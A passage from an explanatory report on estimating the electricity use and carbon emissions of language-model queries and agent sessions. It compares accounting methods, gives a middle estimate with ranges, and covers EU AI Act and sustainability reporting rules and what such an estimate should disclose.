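Llopis-Garcia's figure for the session is also sensitive to the energy assumed for cached tokens. In his formula, re-reading them takes 59% of the electricity and writing 6%. He assumes that a cached token uses a sixth of the energy of a fresh one and notes that nobody has published a measurement. Cho and colleagues have since measured 4% to 8% of a fresh token's energy on open models, which would lower his estimate by roughly 30% to 45%. Both accounting methods also assume that an output token uses about three times the energy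 of a fresh input token, far below the ratio Cho and colleagues measured. Their rates, adjusted for a larger model and the rest of the server, give about 80 Wh for the session, or about 30 Wh with the lower output energy that Oviedo and colleagues' results imply for a busy service.

### A middle estimate

None of these methods has passed a test against the metered energy of a commercial service, so a complete estimate has to combine them. The one below uses these inputs:

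- **Electricity:** 0.34 Wh for the chat answer and 4.7 Wh for the reasoning answer, the reference values that Bahi derived from published estimates, and 100 Wh for the agent session, close to Llopis-Garcia's figure for the largest models.
- **Grid:** 341 g/kWh.
- **Hardware:** 5% of electricity emissions.
- **Training:** 10,000 tonnes divided by 695 trillion tokens, or 0.014 g per 1,000 tokens.

| | Chat answer | Reasoning answer | Agent session |
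|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity emissions | 0.116 g | 1.60 g | 34 g |
| Hardware | 0.006 g | 0.08 g | 2 g |
| Training | 0.014 g | 0.09–0.20 g | 4–29 g |
| Total | 0.14 g | 1.8–1.9 g | 40–65 g |
| Plausible range | 0.04–0.46 g | 0.4–12 g | 16–290 g |

Where training has two values, one allocates it by token and the other in proportion to electricity use. Allocating by electricity raises the reasoning answer's share and cuts the agent's to a seventh. This is fairer for agents because cached tokens take little computing.

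The bottom of each range is Llopis-Garcia's mid-size estimate. For chat and reasoning answers, the top combines Bahi's highest electricity figures (0.99 Wh for chat and 34 Wh for reasoning) with the amounts Watershed attributes to hardware and training. For the agent, the top is Watershed's estimate with cached input counted at a tenth of the energy of uncached input. An agent that runs for hours can far exceed that.

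All three estimates count only the final training run. Including experiments and failed runs could multiply training emissions by about 4 to 10, which would add 0.04 to 0.13 g to the chat answer and could double its footprint. Llopis-Garcia leaves this work out of his factor because he thinks it can't be attributed to a single model, and reports it separately. But he includes data centre construction, a far smaller item, because it passes his 1% threshold. By his figures, all development work equals 0.5 to 2 times the whole factor, so the full footprint should include it.

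### What the rules require

Article 53 and Annex XI of the EU AI Act require providers of general-purpose models to document their models' energy use, but this documentation goes to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, not to customers. The text is ambiguous, but Llopis-Garcia reads the requirement as mainly covering training, because it follows a point about training computation and allows providers to estimate the energy from the computing they used. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk, and providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the rules took effect. In April 2026 the European Commission began consulting on a way to measure AI's energy use and emissions, and on a possible label.

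European law instead puts the reporting duty on the customer. Companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover must report each significant category of supply-chain emissions if climate change is a material issue for them. From the 2027 financial year, the revised European Sustainability Reporting Standards call for them to list purchased cloud computing and data centre services separately where applicable, which would include paid chatbots and APIs. No standard provides an emission factor per token.

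The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's minimum scope for purchased services includes all emissions up to the point where the customer receives the service. Llopis-Garcia interprets this to mean that a figure for electricity alone does not meet the minimum, because the servers and the building also cause emissions before the customer receives the answer. The protocol's standards are being rewritten, and the new version is expected in late 2028.

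The Green Software Foundation's voluntary Software Carbon Intensity for AI specification suggests the token as the unit when a customer scores its use of a language model. It requires a provider that scores its own training to include failed runs, tests of different settings and discarded versions of the model. An International Telecommunication Union recommendation approved in February 2026 also sets out a life cycle method for AI systems, but it needs data that only the provider holds.

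### What an estimate should state

BSR, a sustainability consultancy and business network, advises companies to tell customers what they measured, what they estimated and what they left out, and not to present energy per token as a product's whole footprint. Any estimate per query needs at least these details:

- the number of fresh input, cached input and output tokens, including hidden reasoning, and the number of model calls
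- the model, or the size the analyst assumed and why
- which equipment the electricity figure covers, and whether it comes from a meter, a benchmark or a formula
- the grid's carbon intensity, its year and whether it is location-based or market-based
- the hardware's assumed lifetime and how busy it is
- the training total, whether it includes experiments, and the lifetime tokens or queries that divide it
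- whether the result is a mean, a median or the effect of one more query
- a range, with the assumptions that produce each end

Llopis-Garcia also recommends reporting uncertainty about the model separately from uncertainty about the number of tokens, because better billing data can reduce only the token uncertainty. He suggests that companies keep the billing export and the version of the emission factors they used, so that an auditor can repeat the calculation.

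For the chat answer above, the statement could read: "One model call with 500 fresh input and 500 output tokens emits about 0.14 gCO2e (range 0.04 to 0.46). The model's size is unknown. The electricity figure of 0.34 Wh comes from published estimates and covers chips, servers and cooling. We convert it to emissions using the US location-based average of 341 g/kWh. Hardware adds 5% to electricity emissions. Training emissions of 10,000 tonnes, excluding experiments, are spread over 695 trillion tokens. The estimate is an average share of emissions, not the effect of one more query."
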